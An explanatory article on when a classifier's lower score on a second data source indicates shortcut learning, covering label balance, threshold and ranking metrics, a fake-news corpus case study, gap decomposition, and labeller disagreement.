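# When a drop in score between data sources shows shortcut learning

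## What a cross-source gap is, and the argument that it shows a shortcut

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Developers usually build one with machine learning. They collect labeled examples, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. Because the training and test items come from the same source, a good score shows only that the model works on data from that source. So researchers often run a second test on items that somebody else collected in another place or by another method, and the score is often lower. A common explanation, and sometimes the right one, is that the model picked up an accidental regularity in its training data instead of learning the task as people understand it. The drop can also have other causes, and the two scores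 alone are not enough to identify which one is responsible.

Suppose a firm trains a spam filter on its staff's mail. The *training source* is the corpus, collection process or text generator that supplied the training data, in this case the staff's mailboxes. (If a language model wrote the examples, the *generator* is that model together with its prompts.) The filter correctly classifies 98% of held-out messages from those mailboxes, which is its *same-source score*, and 88% of messages from a university, which is its *cross-source score*. The *gap* is the same-source score minus the cross-source score, here 10 points.

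Suppose the firm's mail server adds a legal footer to every message between colleagues, and spam from outside lacks it. The footer is a *cue*, a feature of the input that a model could use to predict the label. It is a *spurious cue* because it predicts the label in the training source but has no bearing on whether a message is spam. *Cue agreement* is the share of items on which following the cue gives the right label. In the firm's mail, it might be 95%. At the university, no message has the footer, so a model that followed the cue would label every message spam, and cue agreement would equal the share of messages that are spam.

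*Reliance* on a cue is how much the model's output changes when the cue changes and everything that bears on the right answer stays fixed. For example, one can test reliance on a footer by deleting it from a genuine message and checking whether the verdict changes. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue.

The filter may have no shortcut, though. Perhaps the university's spam is better written, or spam makes up a larger share of its mail (a different *label balance*). A difference between sources that lowers the score without the model relying on a spurious cue is a *benign shift*. "Benign" describes only the model's decision rule, since well-written phishing mail that gets past the filter can still harm users.

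### Kinds of shift

Textbooks classify the differences between sources by which part of the data changes. Write x for the input and y for the label. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, the three standard kinds are these:

- **Covariate shift**: the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the relation of label to input, P(y | x), stays the same. A developer trains a cat-and-dog classifier on photographs and tests it on cartoons.
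- **Label shift**: the label balance, P(y), changes, while the inputs within each class, P(x | y), look the same as before. A disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms.
- **Concept shift**: P(y | x) itself changes. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink.

The chapter also describes an extreme case in which every label flips while the inputs stay the same. Someone who sees only the unlabelled inputs cannot detect the change. Any conclusion about a model that rests on two sources therefore needs assumptions about how the sources relate.

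None of the three kinds coincides with shortcuts, as two of the chapter's own anecdotes show. A company trained a roadside detector on images from a game engine, which drew every roadside with the same simple texture. The detector learned the texture and failed in a real car. A face detector did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the picture, because its training data had no such pictures. Both cases look like covariate shift, since what counts as a roadside or a face is the same in either source. The roadside detector had a shortcut, but nothing in the second anecdote points to one. The face detector was given inputs unlike any in its training data, and a model can fail on unfamiliar inputs whatever cues it uses.

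Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, deliberately produced a shortcut under pure covariate shift. They study perception tasks, in which the input determines the label (hair colour in a photograph, say), so P(y | x) is the same everywhere. In their simulation, one feature always gave the right label. A second feature, ten times larger in scale, agreed with the label on 90% of training items but only 10% of test items. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples by the usual method fitted the training data perfectly but got fewer than 40% of the test items right, which is worse than guessing. Its test accuracy was about 90% where the second feature agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not, so the model relied on that feature even though the first was always right.

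In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) give a division that fits the problem better. They consider only features that do not determine the label, and distinguish two ways these can change between sources. *Diversity shift* comes from features that occur in one source and not the other, such as drawing styles missing from the training set. *Correlation shift* comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels. Their standard example is Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green where the link between colour and label reverses at test time. When they estimated both shifts for existing datasets, most showed mainly one or the other. ImageNet-V2 showed a non-trivial correlation shift relative to the ImageNet photo collection, even though the pictures in the two look virtually the same.

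This is useful, but the definitions assume that both sources have the same label balance and the same labelling rule, which is often not true of real pairs of datasets. Correlation shift is also a property of the data, so there can be a lot of it between two datasets even when a particular model ignores the feature involved.

### Where the inference comes from

The term "shortcut learning" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 review by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues. They used it to group failures that researchers had previously discussed under separate names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner). They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions.

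Their toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same arrangement but falls to random guessing when the arrangement changes, so it had learned position and ignored shape. They also give cases from practice, such as image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss cows on a beach. In another case, a pneumonia detector did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. The model could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

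Geirhos and colleagues draw on such cases to sort decision rules into nested sets. Some possible rules fit the training data, and some of those also pass a test on held-out data from the same distribution. Within this last group, the intended rule also works on systematically different data, while shortcuts do not. On this account, poor transfer shows that the model learned a different rule from the one people intended.

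The scheme has no category for a rule that uses the intended features but scores lower elsewhere because the items there are harder. Such a rule could fairly be called an imperfect version of the intended one, but a score table can't distinguish it from a shortcut. This problem hardly arises in the star-and-moon example, because the experimenters built the second set of images to break one regularity. In the pneumonia case, the conclusion that the model used a shortcut also rested on separate evidence that it could recognise hospitals. Most cross-source comparisons have neither advantage. The review recommends tests that have a clear shift and a well-defined intended solution, and that most current models struggle with. The last condition is sensible if the aim is to find weaknesses worth working on, but it may make this problem worse because it favours hard items, which produce a gap for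 nearly any model.

Defining a shortcut by poor transfer also makes the link between the two true by definition, when it should be a finding. If a shortcut is instead defined as a rule that relies on a spurious cue, then poor transfer is evidence of a shortcut, and that evidence can mislead. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) take this view of synthetic speech detectors in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, calling the loss of performance a symptom of the shortcut rather than its definition.

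### The argument in five premises

The inference is common all the same. In research on question answering, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, list a series of papers that train on one dataset, test on others, and assume that the result will expose reliance on spurious features, an assumption that they go on to dispute. Few people who make the inference write it out. Written out, it needs something like the following:

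1. The score means the same thing in both sources.
2. Labellers in both sources fix the right answer in the same way.
3. The items in both sources are equally hard.
4. The inputs differ in no other respect that affects the score.
5. A certain cue, which predicted the label in the training source, predicts it less well in the other source.

Therefore the gap measures the model's reliance on that cue.

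Premises 1 to 4 rule out rival explanations, and each can fail in the spam example. If 90% of the firm's mail is genuine and only half of the university's is, a filter that passes everything scores 90% and 50%, a gap of 40 points, without using any information from the messages (premise 1). If the firm counts unwanted newsletters as spam and the university does not, a filter that has correctly learned the firm's policy will score lower at the university because of it (premise 2). Premise 3 fails if the university attracts more skilful spammers. Premise 4 covers any remaining difference between the sources, such as length, topic, language or formatting. It also covers any *other* spurious cue that weakens at the same time, because the gap would then reflect several cues and the conclusion names only one.

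Researchers can control for some of this. They can compare the model with a *target-trained reference*, the same kind of model trained and tested on the other source, to see how high a score is possible on that source. They can also give a measured feature the same distribution in both sources, either by selecting test items (*matched sampling*) or by keeping all the items and weighting them unequally (*reweighting*).

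Premise 5 supplies the mechanism, and it concerns only the data. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows its importance using a model with two yes-or-no features, a genuine signal that matches the label 77.5% of the time and a cue that matches it 90% of the time in training. With enough data, standard training settles on a rule that relies entirely on the cue, because the cue is the better predictor. On a source where the cue is right 35% of the time, this rule errs on 65% of items, a gap of 55 points from training. On a source where the cue is right 85% of the time, the same rule errs on 15%, fewer than the genuine signal would, and the gap is only 5 points. The word "measures" in the conclusion is therefore too strong even when every premise holds, because the size of the gap depends on the fall in cue agreement as well as on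 reliance.

In a real case from synthetic speech detection, premise 5 holds and premise 4 fails. Rubio and colleagues examined the ASVspoof datasets, which are collections of genuine and synthetic recordings. In the 2019 data, the non-speech around the words separates the two classes well because of how the recordings happened to be made. It separates them less well in the 2021 data, partly because preparing that set removed the non-speech at the start of genuine recordings. But the 2021 recordings have also passed through telephone and internet-call codecs, which the 2019 training data had not. Rubio and colleagues note that a change of channel will hurt almost any detector and does not mean that the detector learned the wrong features. When a detector does worse on 2021 than on 2019, either or both of these changes could be responsible, and their remedy is to alter the suspected cue directly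 in the recordings.

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) makes this inference with fewer safeguards. Haroon trained a language model to spot fake news in one Urdu collection, where fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. Accuracy fell from 92.9% on held-out articles to 50.1% on a second collection, where articles in both classes averaged 160 to 170 words, and the model labelled 99.7% of them fake. Haroon concludes that the model had learned "long means fake". This explanation is reasonable and fits the lopsided predictions, but the collections also differ in topic, with politics in one and much more cricket and entertainment in the other. When Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words and retrained, the same-source score fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. The model therefore didn't need the full difference in length to do well, and it is unclear how much the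 original model used it. The paper's headline macro F1 (an average of per-class scores) of 0.005 on the second collection also deserves caution, because a classifier that labels nearly everything fake on a balanced set should get about 0.33.

### Two models with the same gap

An invented example shows the difficulty. Model A does not use the spurious cue, but some items are harder for it than others. All items are equally hard for Model B, which relies on the cue. Between the training source and the other source, the share of easy items and the rate of cue agreement both fall from 87.5% to 50%.

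| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 95% on | easy items | items where the cue agrees with the label |
| Scores 55% on | hard items | items where the cue disagrees with the label |
| Same-source score | 0.875 × 95 + 0.125 × 55 = 90% | 0.875 × 95 + 0.125 × 55 = 90% |
| Cross-source score | 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 55 = 75% | 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 55 = 75% |
| Gap | 15 points | 15 points |

The argument's conclusion is true for model B but false for model A, because premise 3 fails for model A. Someone who has only the last three rows cannot tell the two models apart. Intermediate cases can give the same numbers too. A model that scores 55% on hard items where the cue disagrees, and gains 20 points when the item is easy and another 20 when the cue agrees, also goes from 90% to 75%, and half of its gap is due to the cue.

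Splitting the test items by cue agreement often helps, but it fails if the easy items are the ones on which the cue agrees. In the firm's mail, for example, routine notes between colleagues are easy to classify and carry the footer, while an odd message from a new client is hard to classify and lacks it. If the overlap is complete, model A scores 95% where the cue agrees and 55% where it disagrees, just as model B does. To separate the models, one has to reverse the cue on the same items and leave the rest of each item unchanged. On the items where the cue used to agree, model A still scores 95%, while model B drops to 55%.

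## Label balance, decision thresholds and the choice of score

Premise 1 of the argument is that the score means the same thing in both sources. This premise is often false, because several common scores change with the label balance even when the model's accuracy on each class stays the same. It is the easiest of the five premises to check, since checking it takes little more than the counts of right and wrong answers in each class.

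### Which scores move

The positive class is the one a detector is meant to find, such as spam or fake news. The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of positive items that the model flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of negative items that it wrongly flags. Each rate is computed within one class, so adding items of the other class doesn't change it. *Balanced accuracy* is the unweighted average of the share of correct answers in each class, so changing only the proportions of the classes doesn't change it either.

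*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are positive, so it depends on the balance between classes. If negative items become more common, the same false-positive rate produces more false positives for each true positive, and precision falls. *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls with it. Accuracy weights each class by its size, so it also changes unless the model is equally accurate on both classes.

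A small example comes from Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. A classifier gets 15 of 25 items right in class x and 10 of 15 right in class y. Opitz then doubles class y and keeps the proportions of right and wrong answers within it. Counting y as the positive class, the scores work out as follows:

| Score | 15 items in class y | 30 items in class y |
|---|---|---|
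| True-positive rate | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| Precision | 50% | 66.7% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

F1 rises by almost 10 points although the classifier is no better. Opitz also shows that macro F1 depends on label balance. Many researchers choose macro F1 because their classes are unequal in size, so this dependence matters in practice.

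The dependence is easy to write down. Let TPR and FPR be the two rates, and r the number of negative items per positive item. Then

F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + r × FPR).

F1 depends on the label balance only through r, so anyone who knows the two rates can calculate F1 at any balance. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini et al., 2019) proposes routinely computing precision and F1 as if every test set had the same reference balance. In its simulations, the model was always the best possible one for the data, and the share of positives was reduced from 50% to 0.1%. Ordinary F1 changed markedly, while F1 computed at the reference balance hardly changed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling the output of language models, uses the same correction.

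### Ranking and threshold

Most classifiers give each item a number, such as 0.8 for "probably spam", and flag the item if the number exceeds a threshold. A model's performance score can therefore drop on a new source because the model ranks the items worse, placing more genuine messages above spam, or because the threshold is wrong for that source even though the model still ranks the items well.

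*ROC-AUC* measures only how well a model ranks items. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive item a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Neither the decision threshold nor the label balance affects it.

*Average precision*, which is closely related to the area under the precision-recall curve, also needs no threshold. It is calculated by ranking the items from the detector's highest output to its lowest, measuring the precision down to each positive item, and averaging those values. Precision depends on the label balance, so average precision does too. For example, if a detector ranks three articles in the order fake, real, fake, the precision is 1 at the first fake article and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. If there are six real articles between the two fakes instead of one, the precision at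 the second fake article drops to 2/8 and average precision to 0.63. ROC-AUC is 0.5 in both cases, because every real article ranks below one fake and above the other.

A threshold chosen on one source can be wrong for another because the label balance differs. A spam filter with a 1% false-positive rate works well when half the mail is spam. When only one message in a thousand is spam, nearly all the messages it flags are legitimate, and a stricter threshold would give a better F1. The threshold can also be wrong because the filter's outputs have shifted, for example if every message from the new source gets a higher number than a similar message from the old one.

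Under pure label shift, a fixed model with a fixed threshold must have the same true- and false-positive rates in both sources, apart from sampling noise. If either rate differs by more than noise, something besides the label balance has changed. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) stress that labels and features often shift together. In their example, customer losses rise in some states and fall in others. A change in label balance is therefore no reason to stop looking for other changes.

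### The ISOT fake-news corpus

ISOT is a widely used collection for training fake-news detectors. It contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from the Reuters newswire, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Since no publisher appears in both classes, a model could separate them by house style without learning anything about truth. Papers that use the corpus routinely report scores above 0.98. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines the reasons for such scores. It is a September 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, who also released the code.

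Verma first removed some obvious giveaways, including the subject field, the Reuters tag and duplicate articles. This left 38,826 articles, 46.1% of them fake. The main model is a linear classifier, which adds up weights for words and word pairs. On a random fifth of the articles, it reached an F1 of 0.9905. It wrongly flagged 24 of the 4,186 real articles as fake and missed 44 of the 3,580 fake ones.

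The *topic-disjoint* test used the corpus's subject labels to keep the training and test topics apart. Verma trained the model on real articles about politics and three categories of fake article ("News", "politics" and "left-news"), then tested it on real articles about world news and the three remaining fake categories ("Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east"). Those fake categories are small, so only 11.9% of the 11,024 test articles were fake. F1 was 0.8067, 18.4 points lower.

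The two scores come from different fitted models, because the model for the random split had trained on all topics. The 18.4-point difference is therefore not strictly a gap, which requires a single model, but this matters little because the second model scored 0.9928 on held-out articles from its own training topics. The switch in topics also changed the label balance by more than a comparison of the two test sets shows. By subtraction, about 60% of the articles in the second model's training pool were fake.

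To remove the effect of the label balance, Verma used *prior-matched resampling*, which is matched sampling with the label as the matched feature ("prior" is another word for label balance). It keeps every fake article in the test set and draws real ones at random until fakes again make up 46.1%. Each draw uses only about 1,530 of the roughly 9,700 real articles, so Verma averaged F1 over 20 draws and got 0.9427.

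The formula above gives 0.943 without any sampling. Siblini and colleagues compared their formula with the average of 1,000 random draws on a set of credit-card transactions and found equally close agreement. The formula also uses all the data, so there is little reason to resample if F1 is the only score needed.

| Score | Linear model, random split | Linear model, new topics | DistilBERT, new topics (five runs) |
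|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.2575 ± 0.0235 |
| F1 with 46.1% fakes | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.6858 ± 0.0251 |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.8049 ± 0.0383 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9910 | 0.9475 | 0.6059 ± 0.0431 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.8610 ± 0.0567 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 0.9457 ± 0.0332 |

For the linear model, recall fell from 98.8% to 95.0%, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.57% to about 5.5% (calculated from the reported recall and balanced accuracy). A change in label balance cannot cause this, so the real and fake articles in the new topics must differ from those in the old. A misplaced threshold cannot be the whole explanation either. If the ranking were unchanged, lowering the threshold enough to raise the false-positive rate would also have raised recall or left it the same, but recall fell. The drop in ROC-AUC from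 0.9995 to 0.9872 confirms that the ranking got worse. A randomly chosen real article outranked a randomly chosen fake one in about 1 in 2,000 pairs in the old topics and about 1 in 78 in the new ones.

The threshold was also off. The best threshold for the same model outputs would have given an F1 of 0.8887 on the new topics, 8.2 points more than the model achieved. Finding that threshold requires the test labels, so somebody without labelled articles from the new topics would probably not reach 0.8887. That F1 also still depends on the label balance, so the gap between it and 0.9918 doesn't measure only lost ranking ability.

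### Average precision is not immune

Average precision does not depend on the decision threshold, but it does depend on label balance. A random ranking would have an average precision equal to the share of fakes in the test set, which is 0.461 on the random split and 0.119 on the new topics. Verma gives the second figure when discussing DistilBERT, but treats the fall in average precision from 0.9995 to 0.9475 as the "genuine" loss of discrimination because the score is supposedly immune to changes in both threshold and balance. The 5.2-point fall combines a worse ranking with rarer fakes.

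It is hard to say how much of the fall in average precision comes from the label balance. On a split by date, with fakes at 11.3% of the test set, the linear model's average precision was still 0.9964, so having few fakes lowers the score little when the ranking is nearly perfect. It lowers the score more when real articles rank among the fakes near the top of the list, as in the three-article example. Computing average precision at 46.1% fakes, by resampling or weighting, would show how much the balance matters. Until somebody does that, the 1.2-point fall in ROC-AUC is better evidence of lost ranking ability, although points of ROC-AUC and points of average precision are not directly comparable.

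Verma prefers average precision because fakes are rare in the shifted tests, and many researchers share this preference. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that average precision has no general advantage when classes are unequal, and shows that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positive labels are more frequent. The main problem in comparing two sources with different label balances is that the balance alone can change average precision, and ROC-AUC avoids this.

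Siblini and colleagues point out that ROC-AUC gives little weight to false alarms when negative items are plentiful. The linear model has a ROC-AUC of 0.9872 on the new topics, but 30% of the articles it flags there are real. ROC-AUC is the better score for checking whether the ranking survived the change of source, while precision at the expected label balance matters more when deciding whether to use the detector.

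### A collapse that is mostly threshold

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters, did better than the linear model on the random split, with an F1 of 0.9992. On the new topics, its F1 averaged 0.2575 over five training runs that differed only in their random seed. Judging by these two scores, almost nothing the model learned seems to have carried over to the new topics.

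ROC-AUC on the new topics still averaged 0.9457, so the model scored a fake article above a real one about 95% of the time, and the best threshold would have raised F1 to about 0.80. In the run that Verma reports in most detail, recall was 0.9992 and balanced accuracy was 0.6131, which implies that the model flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. Its scores had shifted so far upwards that most articles of both kinds were above the threshold.

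Restoring the old balance does not fix this. F1 rises from 0.2575 to 0.6858 when the balance is matched, but the F1 of a rule that calls every article fake would also rise, from 0.21 to 0.63. Most of the apparent recovery would therefore occur even with a rule that ignores the articles' content.

Verma concludes that the larger model exploited the shortcut more efficiently. The ranking evidence supports the weaker claim that DistilBERT lost more ranking ability than the linear model. Its average precision was below the linear model's in all five runs, and label balance does not distort that comparison because both models were tested on the same data. By contrast, when Verma tested the ISOT-trained models on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements, they ranked the statements little better than chance, with ROC-AUC between 0.54 and 0.57, so no choice of threshold could have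 made them classify well.

A model with a misplaced threshold may still be using a shortcut, however. The spam filter that relies on the firm's legal footer as evidence that a message is genuine will give every message at the university a higher number, because none of them has the footer. The order of the messages depends on the filter's other features and may be quite good. Moving the threshold would then improve the score, but the filter would still rely on the footer. Something similar may have happened to DistilBERT if it had learned to treat some feature of Reuters political reporting as a sign of a real article, but these scores can't show whether it had.

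### How much of the drop is due to the balance?

Verma attributes most of the 18.4-point fall in F1 to the change in balance and a misplaced threshold, because restoring the balance raises F1 by 13.6 points, from 0.8067 to 0.9427. One can also keep the error rates from the random split and change only the balance. The confusion matrix gives a true-positive rate of 3,536/3,580 and a false-positive rate of 24/4,186. At 11.9% fakes there are 7.4 real articles per fake one, and the formula gives an F1 of 0.973. On this calculation, the change in balance lowers F1 by only 1.7 points.

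| | Old balance (46.1% fake) | New balance (11.9% fake) |
|---|---|---|
| Old error rates | F1 0.9905; 0.7 false alarms per 100 fakes | F1 0.973; 4.2 false alarms per 100 fakes |
| New error rates | F1 0.9427; 6.4 false alarms per 100 fakes | F1 0.8067; about 40 false alarms per 100 fakes |

Both figures are right. The number of false alarms per fake article is the false-positive rate times the number of real articles per fake one. The false-positive rate rose almost tenfold, and the number of real articles per fake one rose about sixfold. Either change alone would have done modest damage, but together they raised the number of false alarms per fake article about sixtyfold.

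Social scientists have long dealt with the same problem. Two countries may have different death rates because one has an older population, or because people of the same age die at different rates. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting such a difference into a part due to the composition of the population and a part due to the rates within each group. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca separately published a regression version for wage differences. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) explains how the two methods are related, and some writers now call both the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

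Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, gives a version with three terms. For groups A and B, with average characteristics X and coefficients β (what each characteristic is worth in that group), the difference in average outcome is

(X_A − X_B)β_B + X_B(β_A − β_B) + (X_A − X_B)(β_A − β_B).

The first term is the effect of changing only the characteristics, and the second is the effect of changing only the coefficients. The third is an interaction, which is zero unless both differ. For ISOT, the label balance corresponds to the characteristics and the error rates correspond to the coefficients. Relative to the random split, changing only the label balance lowers the score by 1.7 points, changing only the error rates lowers it by 4.8, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 11.9.

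A two-part split must assign the interaction to one part or divide it between them. Verma's comparison assigns all of it to the balance, which gives 13.6 points for the balance and 4.8 for the error rates. Assigning it all to the error rates instead gives 1.7 and 16.6. Jann notes that Oaxaca called the choice of reference group an "index number problem", and often nothing in the data favours one group over the other. Kitagawa's two-part method averages the two splits, which here would give 7.7 points for the balance and 10.7 for the error rates. This treats both splits alike, but it is a convention for dividing the interaction and adds no information about the model.

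Strictly, these methods split changes in averages and rates, and F1 is neither. Accuracy is an average, since each article is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so Kitagawa's method fits it exactly. From the same predictions, accuracy falls from 99.1% to about 94.6%. If the error rates change first, they account for 4.4 of those 4.5 points. If the label balance changes first, accuracy rises by 0.2 points, and the change in error rates then lowers it by 4.8. The order hardly matters because the model does about equally well on both classes in each test. The large disagreement over the role of the balance therefore comes from using F1, which responds strongly to the number of false alarms per fake article.

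### What to report

The full table of right and wrong answers by class, for each source, is the most useful result to publish. Readers can use it to calculate both error rates, as well as accuracy, precision and F1 at any label balance. If a paper gives only F1 and the share of positives, readers can't tell which error rate changed.

ROC-AUC requires the model's numerical output for each item, so researchers should report it separately for each source or release those outputs. If they prefer average precision, they should compute it at the same label balance in both sources. They should also state how they chose the threshold, and if they used the test labels to find the best one, they should mark the resulting score as an upper bound. They should report each F1 alongside the score of a rule that gives every item the same label, because that score also changes with label balance.

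An author who wants to divide a drop between label balance and error rates should report all four combinations, as in the table for ISOT, or at least give the division in both orders. The error rates themselves matter more than the division when looking for shortcuts. On ISOT, the false-positive rate rises tenfold however much of the 18.4-point drop one attributes to label balance. That rise could still reflect a shortcut, harder articles or a difference in how the two sets of topics were labelled.

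## Ambiguous items and differences in labelling

An error rate compares a model's answers with labels, so it can rise because the labels are worse or because they mean something different. Premise 2 rules this out by requiring labellers in both sources to determine the right answer in the same way.

Labellers sometimes misread a message or click the wrong box. Taking the majority of several labels removes most of this *random label error*. Sometimes competent people read an item carefully and still disagree, for instance about a newsletter the recipient signed up for years ago. More labels then show how opinion divides, but they don't produce a right answer. The sources sometimes also define the label differently, as when the firm counts unwanted newsletters as spam and the university does not. Labellers within each source may then agree almost perfectly, so high agreement doesn't rule out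 this problem.

### Random label error

Take a task with two classes. Let a be the share of items that the model truly gets right and e the share of items with a wrong label, and suppose that the two kinds of mistake are independent. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, which happens on a(1 − e) of the items. It also gets credit when both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. That adds (1 − a)e, so

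measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1).

A model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 93.2% if 2% of the labels are wrong and 84.2% if 12% are. The difference in label errors alone creates this 9-point gap.

The loss is proportional to 2a − 1, so label error lowers the scores of good models more than those of poor ones. At a true accuracy of 75%, the same rise in e lowers the score by only 5 points. A larger gap for a stronger model therefore does not by itself show that it relies more on a spurious cue than a weaker model does.

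Anyone who knows e can rearrange the formula to get a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e), where m is the measured accuracy. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because labellers and models may get the same items wrong. With a at 95% and e at 12%, measured accuracy could range from 83%, if every wrong label falls on an item the model got right, to 93%, if every item the model got wrong is also mislabelled.

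*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports an average label error rate of at least 3.3% across ten test sets. On a two-class task, random errors at that rate would lower the measured accuracy of a 95% accurate model by about 3 points. Random errors could produce a 9-point gap between sources only if one source had a much higher error rate than this average.

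### Items on which people disagree

Much of the evidence on disagreement comes from natural language inference. In this task, a person or model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In SNLI and MNLI, two standard datasets for the task, each test label is usually the majority of five votes.

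In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of about 1,500 SNLI items and 1,500 MNLI items on which only three of the five original labellers had agreed. They screened workers on items with a clear answer and blocked those who did badly, which should have limited careless labelling. In the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, the new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

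Five votes can be too few to tell a wrong label from an item on which labellers are evenly split. Two of the SNLI items had each received three votes for entailment and two for neutral. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Of the 100 new labellers, 93 chose neutral, so the old label was probably wrong. In the other, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The new labellers split 50 to 50.

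Disagreement among labellers limits a model's expected score. If one randomly chosen person labels an item, the highest expected score on that item is the share of people who give the most popular answer, which is 50% for the parachute. Majority voting raises this limit but does not remove it. When people split 60 to 40 between two answers, the more popular answer wins a vote of five only 68% of the time. Even a model that always gives the most popular answer will therefore score lower on a source with more items that people disagree on.

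Nie and colleagues estimated this ceiling by having a separate group of workers label 200 items from each set, again 100 times each. The second group's majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. RoBERTa-large, the best of their models though now dated, scored 78.7% on SNLI and 63.5% on MNLI against the new labels. The model's scores differ by 15 points and the human ceilings by 8, so disagreement among labellers may account for a good part of the model's drop. With only 200 items per set, the 8-point difference is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

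The same models got around 90% of items right where people agreed most and about 50% where they agreed least. A large gap in scores could therefore arise because one data source has more items that people disagree on.

In a more recent study, disagreement was not the main cause of the drop in score. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) uses items from SNLI, whose premises are captions of photographs, and replaces the caption with the photograph while keeping the hypothesis. For each of 225 items, the same five people judged both versions. All five agreed on 105 of the text versions and 92 of the image versions, and average disagreement did not differ significantly between the two. Thirteen current vision-language models, none trained for the experiment, scored between 70% and 91% on text and between 45% and 62% on images. They did worse on images at every level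 of human agreement.

The text versions were mostly labelled neutral and the image versions were not, so label balance could also have contributed to the drop. On items whose image version most labellers marked neutral, every model still lost between 12 and 42 points. Riedler and colleagues leave open whether shortcuts in the text helped the models there. Their labellers also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The average was about 5.4 when all five agreed and about 4.7 when they split three to two, which suggests that many splits were between people who were fairly sure of opposite answers.

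### One label name, several definitions

Hate speech datasets can define hate speech very differently. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) compares four collections of tweets, each named after its first author. Waseem's guidelines count a tweet as hateful if it uses a sexist or racist slur, while Davidson and Basile separate hate speech from merely offensive language. Waseem covers only racism and sexism, and Basile only hate against women and immigrants, whereas Davidson and Founta include hate of any type. If a model that had learned Davidson's definition perfectly flagged an attack on gay people, that would be a false positive under Basile's labels.

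*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) reports that macro F1 most commonly dropped by 20 to 40 points in this field's cross-dataset studies up to that time. Shortcuts are a plausible cause. Two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in Waseem's collection, and their tweets are in both the training and test sets, so a model could score well on that test set by recognising how they write. *xList-Hate* (2026), reviewing earlier work, attributes poor transfer to both dataset-specific shortcuts and differences in definition.

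Researchers often merge related categories to make datasets compatible. For example, *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) uses sixteen datasets and merges categories such as "offensive" and "implicit abusive" into a single "hate" class. According to the paper, this may inflate recall on datasets whose original positive class was broader. Even when datasets share a class name, an insult may count as hate in one and not in another.

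Comparing the labelling guidelines is a sensible first check, but it isn't enough. *DefVerify* (2024) tested models trained on six widely used hate-speech datasets against each dataset's definition. For most of the datasets, the models missed aspects of hate speech that the definition explicitly mentioned. Models trained on two datasets with identical written definitions could therefore still learn different things.

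### Relabelling both sources

A more direct control is *blind relabelling*. Researchers draw a sample from each source, remove any marks of origin and shuffle the items. One panel labels all of them under one written definition, preferably the training source's, since the model had a chance to learn that one. The researchers score the model's existing answers against both the old and new labels. If the gap disappears with the new labels, differences in labelling are a likely cause.

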